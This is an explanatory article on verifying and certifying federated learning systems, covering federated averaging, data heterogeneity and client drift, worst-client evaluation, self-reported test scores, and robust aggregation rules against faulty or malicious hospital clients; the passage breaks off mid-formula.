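# Assurance of federated learning systems: how distributed training complicates verification and certification

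## How federated learning works and what an assessor needs to know

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating computer, which merges the changes from all parties. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the name. The work was aimed at phones, because what people type and photograph is good material for training a phone's software, and much of it is private. Hospitals and financial firms have since adopted the method, mostly because privacy law or confidentiality stops them from pooling their records.

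Each party is usually called a *client*, and the coordinating computer is called the *server*. After training the model locally, a client sends the server an *update*, which is a list of numbers showing how much training changed each of the model's parameters. A *round* is one cycle of sending out the model, training it locally and merging the updates. The resulting shared model is called the *global model*.

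An assessor has to decide whether that model is fit to use. For a model that reads medical scans, the assessor might be a regulator, a hospital's safety board or an independent testing firm. Federated learning keeps the training data from the assessor as well as the server, and this causes most of the difficulty in vouching for the model.

### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical training round into five steps. The server selects some of the available clients. It sends them the current global model and a training program. Each selected client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects and combines the updates, and may drop clients that are too slow. It then applies the combined update to the global model.

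The standard rule for the combining step is *federated averaging*, which gives each client a weight in proportion to the amount of data it holds:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢ / n) × updateᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples at client i, n is the total over the clients in the round, and the sum runs over those clients. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' models, which is equivalent because each client's model is the old model plus that client's update, and the weights add up to one.

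In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients. Client A holds 100 examples and sends an update of +0.6. Client B holds 300 and sends −0.2. Client C holds 600 and sends +0.1. The server weights each update by the client's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so the contributions are +0.06, −0.06 and +0.06, and the new value is 2.06. A real model may have millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each one.

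An assessor should notice that, even in this toy case, the server relies on each client to report its count accurately, because it never sees the examples. If client A reported 9,100 examples when it had 100, its weight would rise to 0.91 and the new value would be about 2.55, making the model wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. The averaging rule does not check where a number came from, and McMahan and colleagues explicitly excluded clients that send corrupted updates from the scope of their work. They focused on making the method learn in few rounds, since phones have slow connections.

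Averaging separately trained models does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own sample of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on the second result, because every client in a round starts from the same global model. But this result is experimental, and they acknowledge that averaging models of this kind could in principle produce an arbitrarily bad model. Evidence that each client trained its model properly is therefore not enough to show that the merged model is good.

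### A few institutions or millions of phones

Two rather different kinds of project use the same averaging rule. In *cross-silo* learning, institutions train a model together. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of clients between 2 and 100. Each client has a known identity, is nearly always available and can take part in every round. In *cross-device* learning, the clients are phones, and the population can run to billions. The server cannot select a particular phone, and 5% or more of those that start a round are expected to drop out, for instance when the owner unplugs the phone.

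Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT*, connected eight German university hospitals that together held 8,104 CT images of patients with a narrowed heart valve. The model learned to locate the anatomical points that doctors use to choose and place a replacement valve. This was a research study, not a product. Some medical collaborations have been much larger, such as a 2022 brain-tumour project with 71 institutions, cited in *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*. The plain averaging rule is also still used. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, chose it as a simple baseline for a pilot at three German hospitals, though they trained on public tissue images rather than images from the hospitals' own patients.

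But adoption remains limited, as Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) found when they interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. The obstacles included trust between the parties and the lack of clear standards for evaluating a system, and the paper lists auditing tools as an open need.

For phones, the best-documented case is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model trained under the company's earlier system, in 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 phones in each round. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning on Wi-Fi, plugged in and charged. Only 8.5 million of them contributed, while 20.5 million never received any work from the server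 and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The selection favoured phones that were available often or at hours when few others were. An assessor who wants to know whom the model represents would have to start from figures like these, because nobody can look at the text itself.

That paper mainly describes this system's replacement, which is "federated" only under a broader definition that Google had already proposed. Phones now upload their training data in encrypted form, and only programs published in advance can decrypt it, inside a *trusted execution environment* (a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner). This changes the problem of assurance, because outsiders can inspect the server's programs, but raw data, though encrypted, leaves the phone. The difficulties below apply to the older and still common arrangement, in which participants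 send only model updates.

### Assurance, certificates and certification

*Verification* means checking a specific claim against evidence, such as the claim that a model finds at least 95% of the tumours in a given set of scans. Research on federated learning often uses *verifiability* more narrowly. Avent and colleagues define it as the ability of a client or server to prove to the others that it did its part faithfully, without revealing the private data it worked on. A system can pass one kind of check and fail the other, for example when a hospital faithfully runs the agreed program on badly labelled scans.

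*Assurance* is a wider term that covers both justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use and the work of building that confidence. Assessors often set out the reasoning as an *assurance case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. The top-level claim might be "this model is safe enough to pick out adult chest scans for a second reading". The case breaks this into the narrower claims it depends on and lists the evidence under each, which makes unsupported claims easy to spot.

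A *certificate* and *certification* are different things. In machine learning research, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's behaviour under stated assumptions. It might guarantee that the diagnosis for a particular scan would have stayed the same whatever any single hospital had sent during training. Certification is a decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements, though such bodies often issue a document that is also called a certificate. Anyone competent can check a mathematical certificate, whereas certification requires authority and judgement, and someone is accountable for the decision. A model with a valid certificate about one hospital's influence could still miss half of all tumours, and no sensible body would then certify it. A regulator may also approve a model that has no mathematical certificate.

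An assurance case needs evidence about the finished model, such as its error rate on test scans or its behaviour on blurred images. It also needs evidence about how people made the model, including where the data came from, who labelled it, which code ran and what changed between versions. Software safety standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 62304 for medical devices, require both kinds. Tests cover only the cases that somebody tried, and software that handles one input correctly can fail on the next. Records of specification, review and change give an independent reason to expect good behaviour in untested cases. Safety guidance for machine learning extends these records to the training data and training runs, because data determines much of a learned model's behaviour, as written code does in conventional software.

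The meaning of a test result also depends on how the model was trained. If the test scans were also among the training scans, a high score may show only that the model remembers them. An assessor can search pooled data for duplicates, but in a federation, a patient who visited two hospitals may have scans in one hospital's training set and the other's test set, and neither hospital can see both. Testing is still necessary when the training process is good, because sound local work can produce a poor averaged model, as the digit-recognition experiment showed.

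### Ten hospitals and the checks that go missing

Suppose ten hospitals, each with 1,000 scans, jointly train a model to diagnose a disease. Each hospital has the same number of scans, so its update gets a weight of one tenth. One of the hospitals, or a company they hire, runs the server that coordinates the training rounds. At the end, an assessor receives the global model, any logs that exist and perhaps a set of test scans.

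If the hospitals had pooled their 10,000 scans, the assessor could have checked the dataset for wrong labels, duplicates or missing groups of patients. In the federation, no single person can do that. The design of Tölle and colleagues' eight-hospital study gave them no way to inspect the quality of the labels at the sites, but they found two partial substitutes. They compared the relative positions of anatomical landmarks across hospitals, which can reveal outliers without disclosing anything about a patient. They also had every annotator label samples from the same public dataset to measure how far the annotators disagreed. Both methods are worth copying, but neither fully replaces inspection, because a label can be anatomically plausible and still wrong, and care over shared public images is only indirect evidence of care over the local ones. The lack of an overview also affects accuracy,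 since differences between the hospitals' data (*data heterogeneity*) can degrade the model for some of their patients.

With central training, an assessor can also check what each batch of data contributed by recomputing some of the training steps. A federated update combines many such steps into one. If each hospital goes through its 1,000 scans five times per round in batches of 50, it takes 100 training steps, but the server receives only the net change. An assessor would need the scans to confirm that the change came from them. Often the assessor can't inspect the individual updates either, because the parties use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only their sum. The updates are also unlikely to be kept. McMahan and colleagues argued that they "can (and should) be ephemeral", since they serve no purpose once the server has applied them. Discarding them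 is sensible for privacy, but it removes evidence an assessor could use.

The server's work is no easier to check in most systems. Drawing on experience with Google's systems, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Learning in Practice* that federated learning offers few ways to verify the server's computations, and that even the clients' work can be hard to verify. They say typical practice did not improve in this respect between 2017 and 2024.

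As a last resort, an assessor can rerun the training of a centrally trained model and compare the results. The parameters may not match exactly, since parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, but a large difference in behaviour would need explaining. To rerun the federation, the assessor would need all ten hospitals to take part again with the same scans, software and random choices, and by then some may have deleted records or left. Gboard's training could not be rerun, because nobody can reassemble 8.5 million phones with the data they held at the time.

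These checks are usually missing, but they don't have to be. Ten hospitals are few enough for an assessor to visit. If the hospitals agree, the assessor could sample scans at each site, watch a training run and have every update kept. Contracts and the law determine whether anyone can insist on such access. An assessor could not get comparable access to millions of people's phones, so federated learning is much easier to assess across hospitals than across phones.

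### Who might be at fault

If the ten-hospital model turns out to miss tumours in some patients, any of several parties could be the cause, and an assessor may need different evidence to identify each one.

A *careless client* means no harm, but its staff may have mislabelled scans, changed a scanner's settings halfway through or installed the wrong version of the training program. This is perhaps the most ordinary explanation, and assessors should not overlook it in favour of more dramatic ones.

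A *malicious client* tries to corrupt the model or profit from it. It can alter its scans and labels and then train as agreed, or skip the training and send an invented update. It may aim to make the model worse overall or to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs while performance on other inputs stays normal. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) also describes free riders, clients that collect the shared model without contributing their own data. If one hospital in the ten-hospital project were a free rider, the assessor would believe that the model had been trained on 10,000 scans when it had been trained on 9,000.

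The server often cannot tell whether a strange update comes from a mistake or an attack. Researchers therefore tend to plan for the *Byzantine client*, an unidentified client that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. A defence that works against such a client also works against a careless hospital, but it does not help identify which hospital is responsible.

A *dishonest server* is in a stronger position than any one hospital, because every update passes through it. Avent and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dishonesty. An honest-but-curious server follows the procedure but studies the updates it receives, which can reveal something about the patients whose data produced them. A malicious server also tampers with the training. It could leave out one hospital's updates or deliver a different final model from the one the training rounds produced, and the hospitals might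 have no way to notice. It therefore matters who runs the server. In the pilot by Babendererde and colleagues, the server was in Darmstadt, outside the three hospitals. Gboard's server belongs to the company that designs and ships the model.

An *outside attacker* belongs to none of the organisations, but may eavesdrop on traffic between the hospitals and the server, or break into a machine and act with its owner's powers. An assessor who trusts all ten hospitals as institutions may therefore still have to allow for a malicious client among them.

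Which of these possibilities a system guards against depends on its *threat model*, the designers' stated assumptions about who might attack and what an attacker can do. RTAU's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), an article from the British government's unit for responsible technology adoption, warns that it is often very difficult to say whether real attackers would only eavesdrop or actively interfere, and that a wrong guess can leave a system under-defended. In the same article, Mat Weldon of the UK's statistics office says that most federated systems are custom-built, so every part of each new system must be tested against attack. In his experience, it is easier to design a new federated system than to test one in this way.

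## How differences in local data affect training and testing

The ten hospitals in the example hold equal numbers of scans, but the scans may differ. One hospital may treat mostly older patients, and another may use a much newer scanner. Pooling all 10,000 scans, shuffling them and redistributing them would give each hospital a representative sample of the whole. Statisticians call such samples *independent and identically distributed* (IID), so researchers often describe heterogeneous data as *non-IID*. Heterogeneity can make averaging produce a poor model even when every hospital trains correctly, and it can make a good overall test score misleading.

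### Four kinds of difference

*Feature skew* means the inputs differ between clients while the relationship between input and label stays the same. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in average body mass index, which is a risk factor for diabetes. Differences in equipment also cause feature skew, since the same tumour can look brighter or grainier on one hospital's scanner than another's.

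*Label skew* means that outcomes occur at different rates in different clients' data. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, Tertulino (2025) created an extreme case by dividing 466,351 admissions from a large American hospital database among five care units and treating each unit as a client. Tertulino then trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital. Almost 3% of admissions to the medicine unit ended in death, but labour and delivery had only one death in more than 20,000 admissions, so a model can learn almost nothing from that unit's records about which patients die.

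*Quantity skew* means some clients hold far more data than others. Suppose one hospital held 5,500 scans and the other nine held 500 each. Federated averaging would give the large hospital a weight of 0.55, more than the other nine combined, so the model would mostly suit that hospital's patients.

With *concept shift*, the same label means different things at different clients. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) describes it as a difference in how the clients understand the concept. One hospital might mark any lung nodule over 4 mm as suspicious, while another uses a limit of 6 mm. A 5 mm nodule is then positive at the first hospital but not the second, and a single model given only the scan cannot match both labels. An assessor can often catch this before training by comparing the hospitals' written labelling rules, which contain no patient data.

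Real federations probably contain a mixture of these effects, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and the remedies differ. Collecting more scans at the small hospitals would reduce quantity skew, but it wouldn't help if two hospitals disagree over what counts as disease.

### Client drift

A small example shows how heterogeneity disturbs averaging. Two clients with equal weight train a model that has a single parameter, x. Each client's *loss* measures how badly the model fits its data, and training is meant to reduce it. Client A's loss is 0.5x², which is smallest at x = 0, and client B's is 4.5(x − 10)², which is smallest at x = 10. At the same distance from its minimum, B's loss is nine times as steep as A's, so the best compromise lies close to B's minimum. The combined loss is smallest where its slope, x + 9(x − 10), equals zero, which is at x = 9.

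Now suppose each client trains until it reaches its own best value. A returns 0, B returns 10, and the server's average is 5. Another round doesn't help, because both clients go back to the same values. The server receives each client's final value but not the steepness of its loss, so it cannot find the right compromise. The clients' average loss is 62.5 at x = 5, compared with 22.5 at x = 9.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this *client drift*. Each client moves towards its own optimum, so the server moves towards the average of those optima instead of the true shared optimum. In practice, the drift is partial because clients stop before they reach their own optima. If A and B each take ten training steps per round with a step size of 0.01 (each step moves x by 0.01 times the slope), the server's x settles at about 8.6. With a step size of 0.1, it settles at about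 6.1. With 100 steps of that size, the number each of the ten hospitals takes per round, it settles at 5.0. A single step per round would lead to exactly 9, the shared optimum, but the clients would have to contact the server after every step, which federated averaging is largely designed to avoid.

Smaller steps reduce the drift but require more rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift can slow training even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. A and B both followed the procedure, so this is another case of sound local work producing a poor model. The evidence an assessor requests should include the number of local steps and the step size, because together with the data they determine how far the clients drift.

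In SCAFFOLD, each client keeps a running estimate of the slope of its own loss, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. To correct each local step, the client subtracts its own estimate from the slope it measures and adds the server's average. At x = 9, A's slope is +9 and B's is −9, so the average is 0. Once the estimates have reached these values, the corrected slope is zero for both clients (9 − 9 + 0 for A, −9 + 9 + 0 for B), and both stay at 9. According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), the correction ideally makes all clients converge towards the same optimum.

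The method requires each client to keep its estimate between rounds and send a second list of numbers as long as the update itself. This is feasible for ten hospitals, but not for a phone that joins one round and never returns. The server also cannot check the second list any better than the first.

### What the corrections achieve

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) published the early figures that made this problem well known in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They split three standard datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken keywords) among ten clients. With a random split, federated averaging was about as accurate as central training. When each client held examples of only one class, such as one digit, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on the digits, 51 on the photographs and 55 on the keywords. With two classes per client, the largest losses were about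 2, 16 and 15 points.

As Zhao and colleagues increased the skew, accuracy on the photographs fell from 81% to 74% over the first four-fifths of the range, then dropped to 44% over the last fifth. Giving every client the same small dataset, 5% of the total, recovered about 30 percentage points in the extreme case. Hospitals could do the same with public images, if suitable ones exist, but sharing their own scans would defeat the purpose of the federation. These results come from small networks and an artificial split, so they show that drift can be severe but not how much accuracy a particular medical project would lose. Few hospitals hold only one class of data, although Tertulino's labour ward comes close.

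Newer studies use medical data and report smaller effects. *FedMP* (2025), whose method makes the clients' internal representations of their images more alike, improves on federated averaging by 3.6% and 5.4% on two real image collections from several medical centres. These gains are worthwhile, but a correction that helps in one federation can do harm in another. One example is FedProx, a popular method that adds a penalty during local training for moving far from the current global model. In Tertulino's mortality benchmark, it was the best of five federated methods by the main measure, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. FedProx scored 0.897 and plain averaging 0.857.

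In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) divided brain scans among four simulated hospitals and distorted the scans at three of them, altering contrast at one, shifting brightness at another, and adding noise and blur at the third. Over five runs with different random choices, FedProx gave the worst-served hospital a significantly lower score than plain averaging did. The researchers suggest that the global model already favoured the hospital with clean images, so FedProx's penalty for moving away from that model stopped the others from adapting. This explanation is plausible but untested. A developer who tells an assessor "we used FedProx to handle heterogeneity" still has to show how it affected the hospitals in the developer's own system.

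### Averages that hide a hospital

Suppose the ten-hospital model is right for 96% of test scans at nine hospitals and 76% at the tenth. The average is 94%, the same as if every hospital scored 94%. But at the tenth hospital, the model is wrong for 24 of every 100 scans, six times as many as elsewhere. An assessor who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart, so the developers should report a score for each client and draw attention to the lowest.

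Naseer and colleagues found that papers on federated medical imaging almost never treat performance at the hospital where the model does worst as a main result. They used the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline of a tumour overlaps with the expert's. Federated averaging reached a mean of 0.640, only 0.019 below a model trained on pooled data, but scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.592 to 0.676.

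About two-thirds of that gap would have remained if the hospitals had pooled all their scans. The pooled model had a gap of 0.055 between its best and worst hospitals, and federated averaging widened it to 0.085. This estimate comes from one training run per method, with simulated distortions, and may not hold elsewhere. The study also does not include results for a model trained only on the worst hospital's own scans, so it cannot show whether joining the federation helped or harmed that hospital.

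Other recent studies find gaps of various sizes. In Tertulino's benchmark, scores ranged from 0.809 to 0.902 across the care units where the test was possible, and the smallest and most unusual units did worst. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 69.57% on skin-lesion images but 55.40% at the worst client, even with the improved method it proposes. The gap was small in one training run in *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), a study of lung-tissue images with five simulated clients, where the overall score was above 0.995 and the worst client's was 0.946.

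Worst-client scores need careful reading, partly because studies calculate them differently. Naseer and colleagues tested the model on images with each hospital's own distortion. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026), a study of news classification, tested each client on a shared test set, using only the classes in that client's training data. This method measures whether the model can recognize the client's classes, but in a hospital study it would miss a problem with the client's scanner.

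Chance also affects the lowest of several scores. Suppose the model had a true accuracy of 94% at all ten hospitals, and each hospital tested it on 100 scans. The standard error of each score would be about 2.4 points, and the lowest score would average around 90%. A score of 90% at one hospital would therefore be no cause for alarm by itself, but 76% would be. Each score should come with the number of test scans and a margin of error. For rare outcomes, the number of positive cases matters more than the total. A labour ward with one death in 20,000 admissions cannot usefully test whether the model predicts deaths.

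With thousands of phones, the accuracy of the single worst client is mostly noise, so some researchers report low percentiles instead. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles of client accuracy in a test on photographs of plants and animals. Most of the older methods scored zero at the 5th percentile.

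### Training for the worst mixture

If one hospital matters as much as the average, the developers can build that into the training. Standard federated learning minimises the average loss over all the training data, so each client counts in proportion to its share. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned that target. The people who later use a model may come from the clients in quite different proportions from the training data, and on phones, the proportions depend on such accidents as who was charging a battery. Their method assumes that the future mixture is unknown and prepares for the worst one:

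minimise, over all models, the maximum over λ of Σ λₖ × lossₖ

Here lossₖ is the model's loss on client k's data, and the weights λₖ are positive or zero and add up to one. If the designers allow every possible mixture, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. The method then minimises the highest loss among the clients.

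For clients A and B from the drift example, this gives a different answer of x = 7.5, because the larger of the two losses is smallest where they are equal.

| Shared value of x | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (average of the two optima) | 12.5 | 112.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 7.5 (best for the worst-off client) | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 9 (best on average) | 40.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 40.5 |

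Eliminating client drift would lead to 9, where A is still much worse off than B. Drift keeps training from reaching its intended target, whereas choosing between 9 and 7.5 means deciding what the target should be. Moving to 7.5 helps A but harms B and raises the average loss. Whether that is right for ten hospitals can't be settled mathematically, and the assurance case should record who made the decision and why.

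The training procedure alternates between raising the weights of clients whose loss is high and changing the model to reduce the weighted loss. Mohri and colleagues prove that this converges for convex losses, which have a simple bowl shape. Neural networks do not have such losses, so the proof is encouraging for a diagnostic model but does not guarantee convergence. They also prove that more data does not always remove the need for the method. In their example, two clients see the same input. One always labels it positive, and the other does so half the time. The pooled model predicts a positive label with probability three-quarters, and however many examples the clients collect, the second client does worse than it would under the agnostic model.

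*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the statistical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone may have only a few hundred. The paper therefore groups phones into larger populations and protects the worst-performing group. However, a hospital with careless labels will also have a high loss, so the method will give its mistakes more influence, whereas a defence against bad clients needs to reduce their influence.

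Medical imaging studies still offer little evidence that weighting clients by loss helps. Naseer and colleagues tested q-FedAvg, a milder variant of the agnostic method that gives more weight to clients with higher losses without focusing entirely on the worst. The worst hospital's score rose from 0.592 to 0.596, but over five repetitions they could not distinguish the improvement from chance.

### Hospitals that never took part

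A hospital that buys the finished model without having contributed to it can rely on the results from the original ten only if its patients and scanners resemble a blend of theirs. If the model is at least 76% accurate at every participating hospital, it is also at least 76% accurate for any mixture of their populations, apart from sampling error, because its accuracy on the mixture is a weighted average of its accuracies at those hospitals. The figure doesn't apply if the new hospital's scanner produces images unlike any in the federation. Agnostic training has the same limit, and newer work has not removed the assumption. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also models the true population as an unknown mixture of the clients' populations.

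The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) calls this mismatch *out-client shift* and describes a drop in performance at non-participating clients as common. The per-client scores above do not measure this drop, because both Tertulino and Naseer's group tested on new patients from the same units or simulated hospitals that had trained the model. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) expects the larger sample in a federation to make models generalise better, but warns of unexpected imbalances in accuracy. The same model can show both effects, so a claim that federation improves generalisation cannot replace a test at the hospital that will use the model.

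The ten hospitals can get a rough estimate of the drop by themselves. They train on nine hospitals and test on the tenth, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. This takes ten additional training runs and assesses ten slightly different models, none of which is the final model. Testing the final model at new hospitals gives better evidence, but the number of hospitals matters more than the number of scans. Suppose an assessor picks ten new hospitals at random from all potential buyers, and the model passes at every one. At 95% confidence, the model could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, because if 26% would fail, ten random picks would all pass about one time in twenty. Adding 10,000 scans at the same ten sites would not change this. Volunteer hospitals would provide weaker evidence than randomly chosen ones, since they are likely to be better equipped than the rest.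 A cautious buyer would test the model on its own recent scans before relying on it.

### Checking data that nobody can pool

Poor test results may come from poor training data, which nobody in a federation can inspect as a whole. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a report by the European and Spanish data protection authorities (European Union, 2025), adds that it may be hard to tell whether a single source is credible. The report lists three substitutes for these missing checks.

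In one approach, the server asks clients for statistics about their data and gives more weight to clients whose data seem more valuable. The European Union report suggests that, up to a point, greater similarity between the clients' data gives more assurance of quality. That inference is weak, because a hospital that mislabels 50 healthy patients as diseased and 50 diseased patients as healthy reports the same totals as if it had labelled them all correctly. Ten hospitals that make the same kind of labelling error will also look similar, while a children's hospital with excellent data will look different from the rest. The report also mentions *private set intersection*, a technique that finds the items two datasets have in common without exchanging the datasets. It is more useful for the narrower task of finding patients whose scans are in one hospital's training set and another's test set,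 which it can do if the hospitals use a common patient number.

The second substitute is to measure *model utility*. The server adds one client's contribution to the global model and checks whether the predictions improve. This at least tests something that matters, but the result depends on the server's test set. If the set contains only adults, a children's hospital may appear to make the model worse, and the server would reject the only contribution based on children's data. A slight improvement also doesn't show that all the labels are right, since a hospital with 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones may still improve the model overall. The server also needs access to each client's separate contribution, which secure aggregation prevents.

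The third substitute measures how far a client's training moves the model's parameters. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret a large movement, which may indicate good data when the clients are alike and bad data when they differ. The drift example shows why the measure is hard to interpret. Starting from x = 9, client A moves 9 units to its own optimum and client B moves 1, though neither has bad data. An unusual distance is a reason to contact the hospital, but it does not establish that the hospital's data is bad.

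The European Union report also recommends more ordinary measures against bias. Each site should confirm that its data conversion works, prepare its data in the same way as the other sites, and monitor the make-up of its data, rebalancing it if necessary. The hospital's own staff carry out these checks and can look at the data directly, so they would catch many of the careless errors that the three remote methods miss. However, the assessor must still rely on the hospital's word unless somebody independent visits and inspects a sample.

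### Scores that clients report about themselves

Testing raises the same problem, because the most relevant test scans are also inside the hospitals. *Federated evaluation* sends the finished model to each hospital, which runs it on local test scans and returns only the scores. MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI models, works this way. Federated evaluation gives access to far more varied patients than any public test set and produces the per-client results that an assessor needs.

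But the scores are only as reliable as the hospital's testing. A hospital might include scans that it also used for training or leave out difficult ones, and a dishonest one could invent a number. An honest hospital can mislead the assessor too. If its staff routinely overlook a certain kind of tumour, the error appears in both its training labels and its test labels. The model learns to overlook those tumours, its misses match the test labels, and the hospital reports a high score in good faith.

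Cryptography can limit what clients report without ensuring that their reports are true. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clients submit encrypted counts of the model's predictions for different groups of patients, so that the server can calculate whether the model treats the groups equally. Each client also proves that its count lies within the possible range. This rules out impossible counts, but a hospital with 1,000 scans could still report any number from 0 to 1,000, so the "verifiable" guarantees don't extend to the accuracy of the counts.

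*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) keeps each client's exact loss private, because even that value can leak information about the test data. The server publishes the model, a maximum loss, and a new random number each round to stop clients from reusing old proofs. A client whose loss is below the maximum sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The server checks the proofs and counts how many clients passed. For a small digit-recognition network, each proof took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to produce and about 0.3 seconds to check, and was smaller than a kilobyte.

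If the proofs covered the whole test, a pass from every client would put a ceiling on the worst client's loss and, by the mixture argument, on the loss for any blend of the clients' patients, without any hospital disclosing its score. But Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype checks only the comparison with the threshold, not the running of the model or the calculation of the loss. A client can therefore make up a low loss and still produce a valid proof that it meets the threshold. Because the proofs leave out the model run and the loss calculation, the prototype's speed is also a poor guide to how much computation a full version would need.

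Even a proof of the full calculation would leave the client free to choose its test data, because the public part of the proof identifies the model, the threshold and the round, but not the scans. A hospital could select its 50 easiest cases or label the scans with the model's own answers. To prevent this, the hospital would have to publish a digital fingerprint of its test set before seeing the model, and the proof would have to refer to that fingerprint. Somebody outside the hospital would still need to check that the scans are representative and the labels correct. An independent reader allowed in to do that could also run the model on site and sign the result, which for ten hospitals would probably be simpler than relying on proofs.

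## How far the server can tolerate wrong or malicious updates

The hospitals that report their own test scores also send the updates that make up the model, and federated averaging does not distinguish wrong updates from correct ones. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. Such rules work well when the honest clients have similar data. When their data differ, no training method can guarantee that it will withstand more than a certain share of bad clients, and this mathematical limit depends on quantities the server cannot reliably measure.

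### One client can move a plain average anywhere

Suppose a model has one parameter and nine honest hospitals send the updates 0.10, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. These add up to 1.80, and their mean is 0.20. If a tenth hospital sends x, the server's average is (1.80 + x)/10. The tenth hospital can make the average any target t by sending 10t − 1.80. To make it −5, for example, it sends −51.8.

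The hospital has to know the sum of the other updates to move the model to an exact target, but it can ruin the model by sending any huge number. It could also do this by accident, for example if a software fault multiplied its update by a million.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. A client with any nonzero weight, however small, can send an update large enough to outweigh all the others.

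### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even. If the tenth hospital sends −51.8, the middle two values are 0.18 and 0.20, so the median is 0.19. If it sends 1,000, the median is 0.21. No value it sends can move the median below 0.19 or above 0.21.

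The *trimmed mean* discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad clients the designers want to withstand. With f = 1 and −51.8 in the list, the server discards −51.8 and 0.30, and the other eight values average 0.1875.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the nearest n − f updates, counting the update itself, where n is the number of clients. It then keeps only the update with the smallest total. In the example, it keeps 0.20, which lies in the middle of the honest group. The version described here is slightly adapted and comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). It works whenever fewer than half the clients are bad. The original requires f < (n − 2)/2, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of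 Momentums* (2022). With ten hospitals, the original therefore tolerates up to three bad ones, and the adapted version tolerates up to four.

| Rule | Tenth hospital sends 0.20 | It sends −51.8 | It sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20 | −5.00 | 100.18 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean (f = 1) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every robust rule looks good against crude attacks on a single parameter, but a real update has many parameters, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose honest updates to a model with a million parameters typically differ from one another by 0.01 in each parameter. The distance between two of them is then about 10, which is 0.01 times the square root of a million. A malicious hospital that can guess the honest average could send that average with one parameter changed by 5. Its update would be about 8.3 from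 each honest one, closer than the honest updates are to each other, so Krum would choose it.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they would reject the altered value, but they are vulnerable to a small shift in every parameter at once. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe the field as a "cat-and-mouse" contest, in which researchers design attacks to get round particular defences and then design defences against the latest attacks. The new defences sometimes give uneven results against simpler attacks. A developer's report that a rule withstood several known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a new one.

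A mathematical guarantee covers every attack at once. The usual one, *(f, κ)-robustness*, requires that for any n − f clients who might be the honest ones,

(distance from the rule's output to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean)

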